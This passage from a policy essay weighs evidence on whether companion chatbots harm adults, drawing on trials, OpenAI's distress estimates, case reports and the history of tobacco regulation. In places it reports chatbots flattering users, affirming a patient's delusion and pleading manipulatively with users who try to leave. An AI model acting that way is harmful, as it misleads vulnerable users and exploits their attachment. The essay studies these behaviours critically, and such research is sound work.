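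Premise 4 has some support. In the invented example, each low-risk user accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000, and that risk stayed the same when millions of strangers accepted it too. If a risk is small enough for one adult to take, it is hard to see why it would become too large when other adults also take it.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the most influential argument against adding up harms in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He held that an act is wrong if some individual could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and that individuals may appeal only to their own reasons. So people with small complaints cannot combine them to outweigh one person's large complaint. In Scanlon's example, a technician named Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station during a World Cup match and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the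 broadcast for 15 minutes, but Scanlon thought the station must do it, however many people are watching.

Defenders of personal choice may find this argument awkward. If the annoyance of football fans does not add up, neither does that of chatbot users, so a hundred million people slightly irritated by a disclosure notice could not outweigh one person whose life it would save. On Scanlon's view, users have a strong complaint against a rule only if some of them would lose something important because of it, such as a companion they depend on.

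Whether the product seems acceptable then depends largely on whether it is judged before or after the harm occurs. Beforehand, each user faces a very small risk, which many would accept for a product they enjoy. Afterwards, 10,000 people have suffered serious harm, while everyone else would have lost only some enjoyment if the product had been restricted. Philosophers who judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand tend to permit the product, while those who judge it by how people actually fare tend to restrict it. One objection to judging by outcomes is that it seems to rule out ordinary activities such as driving, since somebody will certainly die on the roads. The problem with judging by prospects is that it allows a policy that is certain to kill people, as long as nobody knows in advance who they are.

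Public health officials can reply more simply that each case is a real person. A total of 10,000 cases means 10,000 people who each suffer, not a vast quantity of suffering that nobody feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics* explains that some theorists regard the public's health as only the health of its members, and that they can still support extensive government action. Scanlon also thought numbers matter when the harms are equally serious. If a rescuer can save either one stranger or two others from the same fate, he thought the additional life was a reason to save the two.

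Premise 4 is false as a general claim. The exhaust from one car does no noticeable harm, but the exhaust from a million cars can make a city's air dangerous. Governments limit each car's emissions without having to prove that any one driver injured someone. Individually permissible acts can therefore justify coercion when their combined effect falls on other people. If chatbots left a town with too few people to meet, as some critics fear, premise 4 would not be a sound objection to its government responding.

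The premise is much stronger where the harm falls on the people who chose the risk. If 10,000 mountaineers who understood the danger die, a believer in personal sovereignty has no more reason to close the mountains after the last death than after the first. But if many of them went up because a guide had lied about the weather, each of those people had a claim to protection, and the total helps show how much expense and inconvenience that protection is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that classical liberals would often still reject measures that infringe individual liberty to produce a collective benefit. Others will want to know how many people chatbots harm, how many they help, and by how much.

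### Trials of loneliness and well-being

Nobody has measured the risks assumed in the invented example. Most researchers have studied whether chatbots change average loneliness or well-being over a few weeks and have found only small changes.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of the person's own choice. By the end, participants were very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes of these changes, such as holidays or the time of year.

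The differences between groups were also tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used voice ended about 0.03 or 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed. People given personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own. The researchers adjusted these figures for the time people spent talking, which weakens the comparison because the experiment itself changed that time. People talked for longer when they used voice.

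More worryingly, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it. However, they chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum. A man whose marriage broke down during the trial, for example, might have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier for the same reason. Average use was just over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, so the trial is a poor guide to how companion chatbots affect people who spend whole evenings with them.

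In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary use alongside the trial. They used software, with no human readers, to check more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. They also surveyed 4,076 users. Most people in the sample used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. Even among the heaviest users of voice mode, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend.

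If harm follows emotional use, it may be concentrated in a small group, which would favour Rose's high-risk strategy. But the software detected emotion, not harm. It would repeatedly flag a woman who told ChatGPT about her mother's death every night for a month, whether the conversations were helping her grieve or keeping her from her family.

A smaller trial had the comparison group that the ChatGPT trial lacked. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which includes a sense of belonging and satisfaction with one's relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika users reported a stronger desire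 for company and support, at around 1.9 on a five-point scale against 1.5 for the word-game players, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

This result is reassuring only about large effects. With fewer than 80 people in each group, researchers will usually detect a difference only if it is close to half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores are spread) or larger. To reliably detect a difference of a twentieth of a standard deviation, they would need about 12,500 people in total.

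By Rose's argument, such a small difference might matter. Suppose loneliness scores follow a bell curve and chatbots made everyone lonelier by a twentieth of a standard deviation. Hardly anyone would notice, but the share of people more than two standard deviations above the original average would rise from about 2.3% to 2.6%, or roughly 280,000 more very lonely people among 100 million users. A shift of the same size in the other direction would reduce the number of very lonely people by a similar amount. Nobody has run a trial large enough to tell these possibilities apart.

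The best results so far come from a product designed to improve well-being. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave the Flourish app to about half of 486 students on three American campuses and put the rest on a waiting list. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks users about their mood and suggests activities such as keeping a journal, taking a walk or complimenting a friend. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, and slightly faster among students with the app. They also gained a little in resilience and sense of belonging. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

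One reason for caution is that students who received an app and were told it was for their well-being may have expected to feel better, while those on the waiting list had nothing to try. Another is that two of the researchers work for Flourish's maker and sit on its board. De Freitas, whose audit of companion apps found no manipulation by Flourish, advises the company and owns shares in it. Unlike most companions, the app directs users back to other people. If that explains the gain in belonging, as it might, the trial is better evidence for that design than for chatbots in general.

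People also need to know what they would otherwise have done with their time. In experiments that De Freitas describes, talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, people who texted a companion every day became less lonely, but those who texted a randomly assigned fellow participant improved more. The people in the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. A companion could therefore help someone who would otherwise spend the evening watching videos, but be a poor substitute for time with a friend.

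Hardly any studies have lasted longer than a few weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged with chatbots tended to spend less time with other people in person and to have lower well-being. The associations were weak, and initial chatbot use did not directly predict well-being a year later. The researchers measured later chatbot use and later social contact at the same time, so they could not tell whether chatbots had replaced friends or people who had lost friends had turned to chatbots. More than 60% of the original participants did not complete the second survey, and they may have fared better or worse than the rest.

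In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues reported a survey of 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month. Thirty of them, or 3%, said it had halted their suicidal thoughts, which is good evidence that some users credit Replika with helping them through a crisis. Defenders of companion chatbots can cite this result, because if even a few of the 30 were right, Replika may have saved lives, and a measure of average loneliness would miss that. But the survey cannot show how many crises Replika ended, because it had no comparison group and suicidal thoughts often pass without help from an app. It also covered only people who had kept using Replika, so it left out anyone who had quit because it made them feel worse.

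### What people do with advice

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change jobs may not be lonely, so the effects of advice need separate evidence. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies.

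Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The figure stayed above 60% for the most consequential suggestions. When the researchers gave the chatbot personal information about the user, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%.

This may overstate the chatbot's influence, because 59.5% of the people who had talked about hobbies also said they had followed its advice. Much AI advice, such as getting more sleep, is easy to agree with, and some people had probably already planned to do what the chatbot suggested. All these figures are also self-reported.

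Discussing a problem did not make people happier in any lasting way. Immediately afterwards, they felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. People who said they had followed the advice felt better than those who had not, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies, so it may mean only that people who are ready to make changes also tend to feel better again.

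Well-being is an incomplete test of advice, however. A tenant who learns that a landlord must return the deposit is better off by that amount, even if a mood questionnaire three weeks later shows no improvement. A patient who correctly learns that a rash is harmless may avoid a trip to the doctor. The trial undermines the claim that talking through problems with a chatbot makes people happier, but it did not test whether they made better decisions.

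The study by Luettgau and colleagues also provides some evidence on safety. A second AI model intercepted harmful advice before anyone saw it. After reviewing the intercepted messages, the researchers judged that 0.09% of everything the chatbot wrote was potentially harmful, and that 22 participants, just under 1%, would have seen at least one such message. These were single conversations about mostly everyday problems, so the rate could be much higher for a person in crisis who talks for hours.

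An experiment with real money gave a different result on chatbots' influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some received no advice. The sample of 572 included the human advisers.

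| Advice | Average donation |
|---|---|
| From ChatGPT | £25.80 |
| From another person | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Participants still thought ChatGPT more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It was also more sycophantic, endorsing the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with participants, it suggested donating about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. It had apparently adapted to the people it was advising, which may be why it did not change their minds.

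The two studies are compatible, because people may readily follow advice that suits them and ignore advice that would cost them money. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it gave bad reasons, which also suggests that people do not follow chatbots blindly. But Maier and colleagues' experiment had only about 150 people in each group and could have missed a modest effect. The ChatGPT group donated £4.60 less than the group without advice. If ChatGPT caused that difference, charities could lose a large amount across hundreds of millions of users.

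Maier and colleagues also question whether earlier research exaggerated the gap in sycophancy between chatbots and humans. Cheng and colleagues took most of their human replies from Reddit, where people are unusually argumentative. When Maier and colleagues compared ChatGPT with people given similar instructions, the gap remained wide. ChatGPT's sycophancy is therefore probably real, though it did not make people more or less generous in this study.

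### Counting people in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations containing explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

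These numbers do not show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. About one in twenty American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide each year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many users who are in danger. The proportion is much higher among callers to telephone crisis lines, but that is not evidence that crisis lines cause suicide.

Suppose that 1,200 of the 1.2 million people would have attempted suicide that week if ChatGPT had not existed. If their conversations lowered or raised the number of attempts by a tenth, there would be 120 fewer or 120 more, but OpenAI's estimate would be 1.2 million either way. To tell which had happened, researchers would need to compare these users' outcomes with those of similar people who had no chatbot, or one with different safeguards.

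The estimate is uncertain even as a count of people in distress. OpenAI relied on automated detection, which can miss people who hide their intentions and flag people who are writing fiction. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can alter the figures considerably. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

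The figure does support a duty to respond well to these users. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous reply to 1% of them, it would endanger 12,000 people a week. That is a strong reason for the suicide protocols that the twelve state companion laws require, whether or not ChatGPT made anyone suicidal.

### Lawsuits and reports of delusion

Lawsuits and medical case reports describe individuals in much more detail than any survey does. A lawsuit can reveal what the chatbot said, what the company knew about the danger, and whether it could have used a safer design. These facts can justify action against a company even without an estimate of how often the harm occurs. If a company knew that its chatbot encouraged delusions and released it anyway, one victim would be enough to show that it acted badly.

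Causation is harder to establish. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, and many cases settle before a court tests them, as the suit over Sewell Setzer's death did. A jury's finding that a chatbot contributed to one person's death would show that such a death can happen, but not whether it happens to one user in a thousand or one in ten million.

Doctors can sometimes identify a cause from a few cases. In 1961, they linked the drug thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborns, partly because those defects were otherwise extremely rare. But psychosis and suicide are much more common. Among hundreds of millions of chatbot users, some would become psychotic in any given month even without chatbots, and a person who is becoming psychotic may well talk to a chatbot about it.

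In 2025, Joseph Pierre and fellow psychiatrists in San Francisco published the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot told her she was not crazy. She was also taking a prescribed stimulant and had gone without sleep. She recovered with treatment but became ill again some months later, after more intensive chatbot use. By then she had also stopped her antipsychotic medicine and was sleeping badly again. The chatbot's reassurance very probably fed her delusion, but it is impossible to tell from her case alone whether she would have had one without it.

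Reports like this are useful as warnings because they identify patterns, such as a chatbot agreeing with a grandiose or paranoid belief, that researchers can test and companies can try to prevent. They are much less useful for comparing benefits with harms, because people report the two differently. Bereaved parents may sue a company, while someone who decided not to kill himself after a conversation with Replika has no reason to go to court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long-running debate about whether people may favour identified victims over statistical ones. That debate is relevant here because the people chatbots have harmed are often publicly identified, while most of those they have helped appear only in survey percentages.

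### What an average of zero can hide

Most of the trials found average effects close to zero, but an average can hide large differences between people. If nine users of a companion chatbot each gain one point on a well-being scale and the tenth loses nine points, the average change is zero even though every user's score changed.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots affect people differently. Fang and colleagues found that people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were more likely to be lonely after four weeks. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had done more good for their relationships, though their social health scores were no better. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), a newer study, cites research in which the effects varied with age, attachment style and patterns of use. These findings are tentative because researchers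 who compare many subgroups will find some differences by chance. Cachia and colleagues looked for differences by background and initial mental health, and found none that remained after they corrected for this problem.

Luettgau and colleagues measured how many participants got worse after talking to a chatbot. Two to three weeks later, about 6–8% of each group had deteriorated noticeably on a short measure of depression or anxiety. The rate was much the same whether people had discussed a personal problem or only their hobbies, so discussing a personal problem did not seem to make deterioration more likely. Some people's mental health worsens in any three-week period, and without the hobbies group, this could have looked like harm to 7% of users, or seven million people out of 100 million. Because both groups had used a chatbot, the comparison cannot rule out harm common to both.

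Trials of this size also cannot detect very rare harms. If nobody in a trial of 2,300 people suffers a particular injury, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 770. Statisticians get this limit by dividing three by the number of participants. The low-risk users in the invented example had a risk 13 times smaller, yet 10,000 of them came to harm. To rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 participants and no injuries.

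An average can hide harm to individuals, which matters to anyone who takes the separateness of persons seriously. If a companion chatbot makes one woman lonelier and a stranger less lonely, the stranger's gain does nothing for her. A defender of chatbots who rejects Rose's total because nobody bears a sum of harms therefore cannot treat an average effect of zero as proof that nobody was hurt.

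## The tobacco precedent

Tobacco is the clearest example of governments restricting an adult's choice because of harm measured across a population. Nearly everyone now accepts at least some of those restrictions, so smoking is a tempting comparison for people who want to regulate chatbots. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how researchers proved that smoking kills, how governments used that proof, and how much of either applies to chatbots.

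### How researchers proved that smoking kills

Between 1922 and 1947, annual deaths attributed to lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 to 9,287. Some experts thought the rise reflected better diagnosis, while others suspected car exhaust, dust from tarred roads, or tobacco. Richard Doll, a physician, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, looked for the cause among patients in London hospitals. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) compared the smoking histories of 709 people with lung cancer and 709 people of the same sex and similar age who had diseases other than cancer.

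Almost all the men smoked, but non-smokers were rarer among those with lung cancer (2 of 649, or 0.3%) than among the other men (27 of 649, or 4.2%). Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a million times. Among the men who smoked, 26% of those with lung cancer smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the others. Doll and Hill estimated that the risk rose roughly in proportion to the amount smoked and was about 50 times higher for these heavy smokers than for non-smokers, though they called the estimate speculative.

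Doll and Hill then looked for other explanations. The interviewers nearly always knew who had lung cancer and might have exaggerated those patients' smoking. But 209 patients the interviewers had believed to have lung cancer turned out not to have it, and their recorded smoking habits matched those of the other patients without the disease. Lung cancer could not have made people smoke, since they had started smoking before they fell ill. Doll and Hill could not think of anything that would both lead people to smoke and give them cancer decades later.

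The statistician Ronald Fisher could. He suggested that some people's genes inclined them both to smoke and to develop cancer. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues gave a mathematical reply. If smoking does not cause the extra cancer and a single hidden factor does, then:

share of smokers with the factor ÷ share of non-smokers with the factor ≥ smokers' risk ÷ non-smokers' risk

If a gene alone explained why smokers had nine times the risk of lung cancer, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Nobody had found such a gene.

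In 1951 Doll and Hill also began to follow healthy people, asking British doctors about their smoking and then recording who died and of what. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) reports that the study lasted 50 years and covered 34,439 men. Men born between 1900 and 1930 who continued to smoke cigarettes died about ten years younger than those who never smoked, and smoking killed about half of them. It killed two-thirds of the continuing smokers born around 1920, according to Cancer Research UK's *50-year tobacco study shows smokers lose a decade of life* (2004). Men who stopped at 50 gained about six years of life, and those who stopped at 30 avoided almost all the danger.

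By then the scientific question had long been settled. In 1962 Luther Terry, the US Surgeon General, announced a committee to review the evidence. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* describes how he invited health charities, government agencies and the tobacco industry's lobby to nominate members, and accepted only people who had taken no position on tobacco. The ten members reviewed more than 7,000 articles. In seven studies that followed people over time, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. The committee concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men and called for "appropriate remedial action", but did not say what the action should be. It also described smoking as a habit rather than an addiction, which later reports reversed.

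### Hill's considerations applied to chatbots

The argument with Fisher led Hill to ask more generally when an association is good evidence of a cause. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), he suggested nine things to consider. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* points out that he did not mean them as "hard and fast rules", and a claim can be true without meeting all of them.

The table applies them to the claim that chatbots make adults lonelier or harm their mental health.

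| Consideration | Smoking and lung cancer | Chatbots and loneliness or poor mental health |
|---|---|---|
| **Strength:** is the association large? | Met: about tenfold | Not met: weak associations, tiny differences in trials |
| **Consistency:** do different studies agree? | Met | Not met: users ended up lonelier, less lonely or unchanged |
| **Specificity:** is the effect tied to one cause? | Partly met: most cases are in smokers, but smoking causes other diseases too | Not met: loneliness and depression have many causes |
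| **Temporality:** did the cause come first? | Met | Partly met: lonely people may seek out chatbots |
| **Gradient:** does more exposure do more harm? | Met | Partly met: heavier users were lonelier, but chose how much to talk |
| **Plausibility:** is there a believable mechanism? | Met | Met: chatbots could displace company or reinforce delusions |
| **Coherence:** does it fit other known facts? | Met: deaths rose after cigarettes spread | Not shown: no established rise in illness that follows chatbot use |
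| **Experiment:** does changing the exposure change the outcome? | Met: quitting lowers the risk | Not met: average effects in trials were close to zero |
| **Analogy:** do similar causes have similar effects? | Weakly met | Weakly met: other products can be habit-forming |

Only plausibility is clearly met, and it is among the easiest criteria to meet because people can think of a mechanism for almost anything. The lack of a strong association is more serious. By Cornfield's reasoning, if heavy chatbot users were 20% more likely than other people to be depressed, a hidden cause would need to be only 20% more common among them to explain the whole difference. Divorce, unemployment or a long illness could easily be that much more common.

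Chatbots are easier to study than cigarettes only in that researchers can run experiments on their use. No researcher could have told people to smoke for 40 years, but several teams have randomly assigned people to use chatbots. A trial that looks for an effect and finds little is better evidence of safety than no trial, but these trials lasted only weeks and were too small to detect rare injuries.

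The evidence is stronger for narrower claims about specific chatbot features. Kirk and colleagues found in a randomised trial that warmer chatbots produced more attachment, and De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative replies to a goodbye kept people talking. In both experiments the cause came before the effect, and both mechanisms are plausible. Other teams still need to replicate the results, but they give legislators better grounds for regulating those features than any evidence so far gives for treating chatbots in general as a cause of illness. Claims about suicide and psychosis are harder to assess because the evidence is mostly individual cases.

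Hill also wrote about when to act, a part of his paper that *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* considers much neglected. He thought the evidence required should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, because little would be lost if the suspicion proved wrong. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes they enjoyed. A rule against chatbots begging users to stay is more like restricting the drug, while taking away someone's companion is at least as serious as taking away their cigarettes.

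### From warnings to a generational ban

Once smoking was proven to cause cancer, the United States began by informing smokers rather than banning cigarettes. In 1965, Congress required a health warning on every cigarette packet. Even a firm believer in personal choice can accept such a warning, because it helps smokers choose and leaves the product unchanged. In surveys, the share of Americans who believed smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968, though the publicity around Terry's report probably did more to change their beliefs than the warnings did.

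The Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969 banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. The usual justification is that advertising recruits new smokers, many of them young, and makes a dangerous product seem normal. An adult loses little by missing an advertisement, but the ban limits what a company may say about a legal product.

Governments taxed tobacco to raise money long before the medical evidence against smoking. Doll and Hill noted that after Britain sharply increased its tobacco duty in 1947, many people smoked much less, but often returned partly or wholly to their old habits within months. Later research found more lasting effects. In rich countries, a 10% rise in price typically reduces consumption by about 4%. Taxes leave the decision to the smoker, but they take a larger share of a poor smoker's income than of a rich one's.

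Smoke-free laws were based instead on harm to bystanders. In 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer in non-smokers. Living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk by about 20–30%, far less than smoking does. This smaller risk still justified banning smoking in workplaces and pubs, as England did in 2007, because a barman who breathes his customers' smoke has not chosen it. Mill's harm principle supports these laws directly, whether or not smokers choose freely. None of the effects of chatbots measured so far harms bystanders in this way.

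The United Kingdom has now gone furthest. Under the Tobacco and Vapes Act, which became law on April 29, 2026, shops may never sell tobacco to anyone born on or after January 1, 2009. The ban will have no practical effect until January 2027, when the oldest people it covers turn 18 (Hart, 2026, *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 becomes law*). It restricts sellers and people who buy on someone else's behalf, but does not make smoking a crime. People who already smoke can keep buying cigarettes.

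The UK Government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026) gives the official case for the law. Smoking causes around 80,000 deaths a year in the UK, and England's Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, argued that cigarettes "take choice away by addicting people". This is an argument from autonomy, but the law will eventually restrict sales to adults. In 2060, a shop will be allowed to sell cigarettes to a 51-year-old born in December 2008 but not to one born in January 2009.

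The Maldives enacted a generational ban in May 2025, according to the University of Bath's *Tobacco control researchers welcome the landmark Tobacco and Vapes Act*. New Zealand passed one in 2022 with the same birth-date cutoff as Britain's, but a new government repealed it in February 2024, before it affected anyone. Both countries had the same medical evidence, so they disagreed about what it justified.

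Britain's ban came 62 years after the Surgeon General's report. Until then, every measure left adults able to buy cigarettes, and governments could see what warnings and taxes had achieved before going further. Twelve American states already require companion chatbots to carry a disclosure, similar to the warning on a cigarette packet. Banning romantic chatbots for adults now would skip most of the stages that came between warnings and a ban on tobacco.

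### Whether smokers choose to smoke

The political philosopher Robert Goodin made the best-known argument that smokers do not consent to the danger. In *No Smoking* (1989), he claimed that few of them truly appreciate it. He thought this required grasping emotionally what lung cancer would be like, as well as knowing the odds of getting it. He also argued that addiction makes quitting so hard that continuing to smoke does not count as consent, and that most smokers were addicted before they were old enough to consent.

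Goodin later argued that a policy is hardly objectionable when it overrides a preference people wish they did not have. His argument applies Frankfurt's example of the unwilling addict to law, and surveys give it some support. About 70% of American smokers say they want to quit, and in a survey across four countries, about 90% of smokers agreed that they would not have started if they could do it over again.

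Grill and Voigt (2015), in *The case for banning cigarettes*, share Goodin's wish for strict regulation but think his argument covers fewer smokers than he supposed. A 20-year-old can hardly grasp emotionally what emphysema will be like at 60, but most people cannot grasp what having children will be like either, and nobody thinks the state should therefore decide for them. Goodin said that 95% of smokers became addicted before adulthood, whereas British surveys suggest that 55–66% began smoking regularly before 18. One study found that almost 40% of daily smokers did not meet the criteria for nicotine dependence.

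The claim that smokers are badly informed is also open to dispute. The Cato Institute's *Do Smokers Have Rights?* cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who found that smokers tend to overestimate the dangers of smoking.

Grill and Voigt also noticed a gap in the argument from unwanted desires. A smoker may wish she didn't want cigarettes and still not want the government to ban them. In surveys from several countries, only 25–38% of smokers supported a ban. Likewise, if half of heavy chatbot users said they would like to talk to their companion less, it would not follow that they wanted legislators to restrict their use.

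Their own case for a ban rests mainly on well-being. They accept that many smokers choose freely enough to deserve respect, and that a few, such as an occasional cigar smoker or a man of 90, would be worse off without tobacco. But they think ten lost years of life, repeated across millions of people and concentrated among the poor, outweigh both concerns. They find the case stronger still when it includes people not yet born, who would grow up without cigarettes and hardly miss them.

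This reasoning accounts for what a ban takes from people, but it depends on the size of the harm. When the harm is a loss of ten years of life, almost any reasonable weight on liberty leads to the same conclusion, but when it is a difference of 0.03 points on a loneliness scale, the conclusion depends on that weight. The point about future people is also weaker for chatbots, because someone who grew up without them might miss out on good advice or comfort they would have valued.

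To simplify their case, Grill and Voigt assumed that a ban would work perfectly, with no black market, and compared it only with the present situation, not with milder alternatives. Halliday (2016), in *Tobacco bans and smokers' autonomy*, raises the question of what is morally lost when a government forces people to stop smoking although it could influence them without coercion.

The American philosopher Jessica Flanigan rejects bans altogether. Flanigan (2016), in *Double standards and arguments for tobacco regulation*, agrees that smoking is extremely unhealthy and that the industry deserves criticism, but accepts only policies that help people quit without prohibiting anything. She accuses her opponents of four double standards:

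- They treat nicotine more strictly than other threats to autonomy.
- They treat tobacco companies more strictly than other harmful industries.
- They let public health officials do things to people that they would condemn in a private citizen.
- They assume perfect enforcement of their own proposals, then judge a freer system by its messy results.

The second charge, of a double standard, is the weakest for tobacco, because few legal products kill half their long-term customers, and that could justify harsher treatment. The charge is much stronger for chatbots, since a legislator who wants to limit companions because they are absorbing and profitable should explain why the same limit would not apply to video games or romance novels. Flanigan's fourth charge is also relevant, because an adult whose companion disappears may turn to an unregulated one abroad.

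### How the industry manufactured doubt

Tobacco companies answered the early studies with a public relations campaign. In January 1954 they placed a statement in more than 400 American newspapers, disputing that the link was proved and promising to pay for research. For decades afterwards, they funded scientists to study other possible causes of cancer and insisted that the question was still open. An executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson explained the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a US federal judge ruled that the major companies had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

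The strategy worked because someone can always propose another hidden cause. A government that waits until nobody objects will never act, and the seller profits from every year of delay. Hill answered that all scientific work is incomplete, and that this does not entitle anyone to ignore what is already known.

However, tobacco companies were casting doubt on strong evidence, whereas the evidence that chatbots cause widespread harm is weak. The independent researchers who ran the trials are among those who say so. It would be lazy to call every sceptic a merchant of doubt, and equally lazy to demand certainty. It is more useful to ask what result would change a sceptic's mind, and whether the company will let outsiders look for it. AI companies hold the conversation records that researchers would need to find rare injuries. A company that refused access to them while complaining that nobody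 had proved harm would be using the tobacco industry's tactic, whether or not its product was harmful.

Industry research can still be sound, so it needs the same scrutiny as any other. The Surgeon General's committee dismissed two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no extra deaths among its workers, many of whom smoked heavily. The committee objected to the studies' design, because the company had compared its workers with the general public, which includes people too ill to hold a job, and had not recorded which workers smoked.

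### How far the analogy holds

Chatbots resemble tobacco in three ways. Both can become habits that some users regret. Both earn more for their makers when people keep coming back, an incentive that can lead companion apps to plead with users who try to leave, as some have done. Harm from either could also take a long time to appear.

The doctors' study shows such a delay. In the 1950s, cigarette smokers aged 70 to 89 had a death rate only 16% higher than non-smokers of the same age. By the 1990s, it was nearly three times the non-smokers' rate. The older generation had mostly started later or smoked fewer cigarettes, while the younger had smoked heavily since youth. Doll and colleagues observe that even in the 1980s, experts greatly underestimated the full danger. Hardly anyone has used a companion chatbot for even ten years, so good results from a three-week trial offer little reassurance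 about long-term use.

But the possibility of delayed harm is not evidence that harm is coming, since a harmless product would also look harmless after three weeks. There were also strong early signs that smoking was harmful. By 1950, Doll and Hill could detect its effect by comparing about 1,400 hospital patients, and studies of chatbots have found no comparable signal.

The risks differ greatly in scale. In the earlier invented example of Rose's arithmetic, each low-risk chatbot user had a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm each year. Over 50 years that comes to about 1 in 200, while a persistent smoker's chance of dying from smoking is about 1 in 2. The benefits differ too. Cigarettes offer pleasure, stress relief and slightly better concentration, and Grill and Voigt are right to count these. Chatbots also offer company and information, and some users say a chatbot got them through a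 suicidal crisis.

Chatbots are also much easier to change than cigarettes. Burning tobacco produces the poisons that kill smokers, so nobody can make a safe cigarette, and a government has to reduce smoking to prevent the deaths. A developer can stop a chatbot from pleading, flattering or claiming to suffer and still have a chatbot that people like. The closest parallel in tobacco policy may be the e-cigarette, which delivers nicotine without smoke. Britain's new law restricts how companies market e-cigarettes but keeps them available to adult smokers who want to quit.

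Tobacco also gives regulators a reason to check claims that a product has been made safer. Companies sold "light" cigarettes for decades as a milder choice, and machines that measured the smoke recorded less tar. But people who switched took deeper puffs or smoked more, and were no safer. A chatbot company that announces a less addictive version could be making the same mistake, so a regulator would need to test the new version on people using it as they normally do.

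## The gambling precedent

In chapter V of *On Liberty*, Mill thought the law had to tolerate gambling, but asked whether it also had to tolerate keeping a gambling-house. The same question arises for chatbots, because the adult who chooses a companion chatbot and the company that profits from that adult's repeated use may not deserve the same protection.

### Mill on the gambling-house

Mill began by arguing that if adults may do something at their own risk, they must also be free to discuss it and encourage each other to do it, so the law should not punish a friend who suggests an evening of cards. Mill was less sure about people who earn their living by promoting what the state considers an evil, because their encouragement is not impartial.

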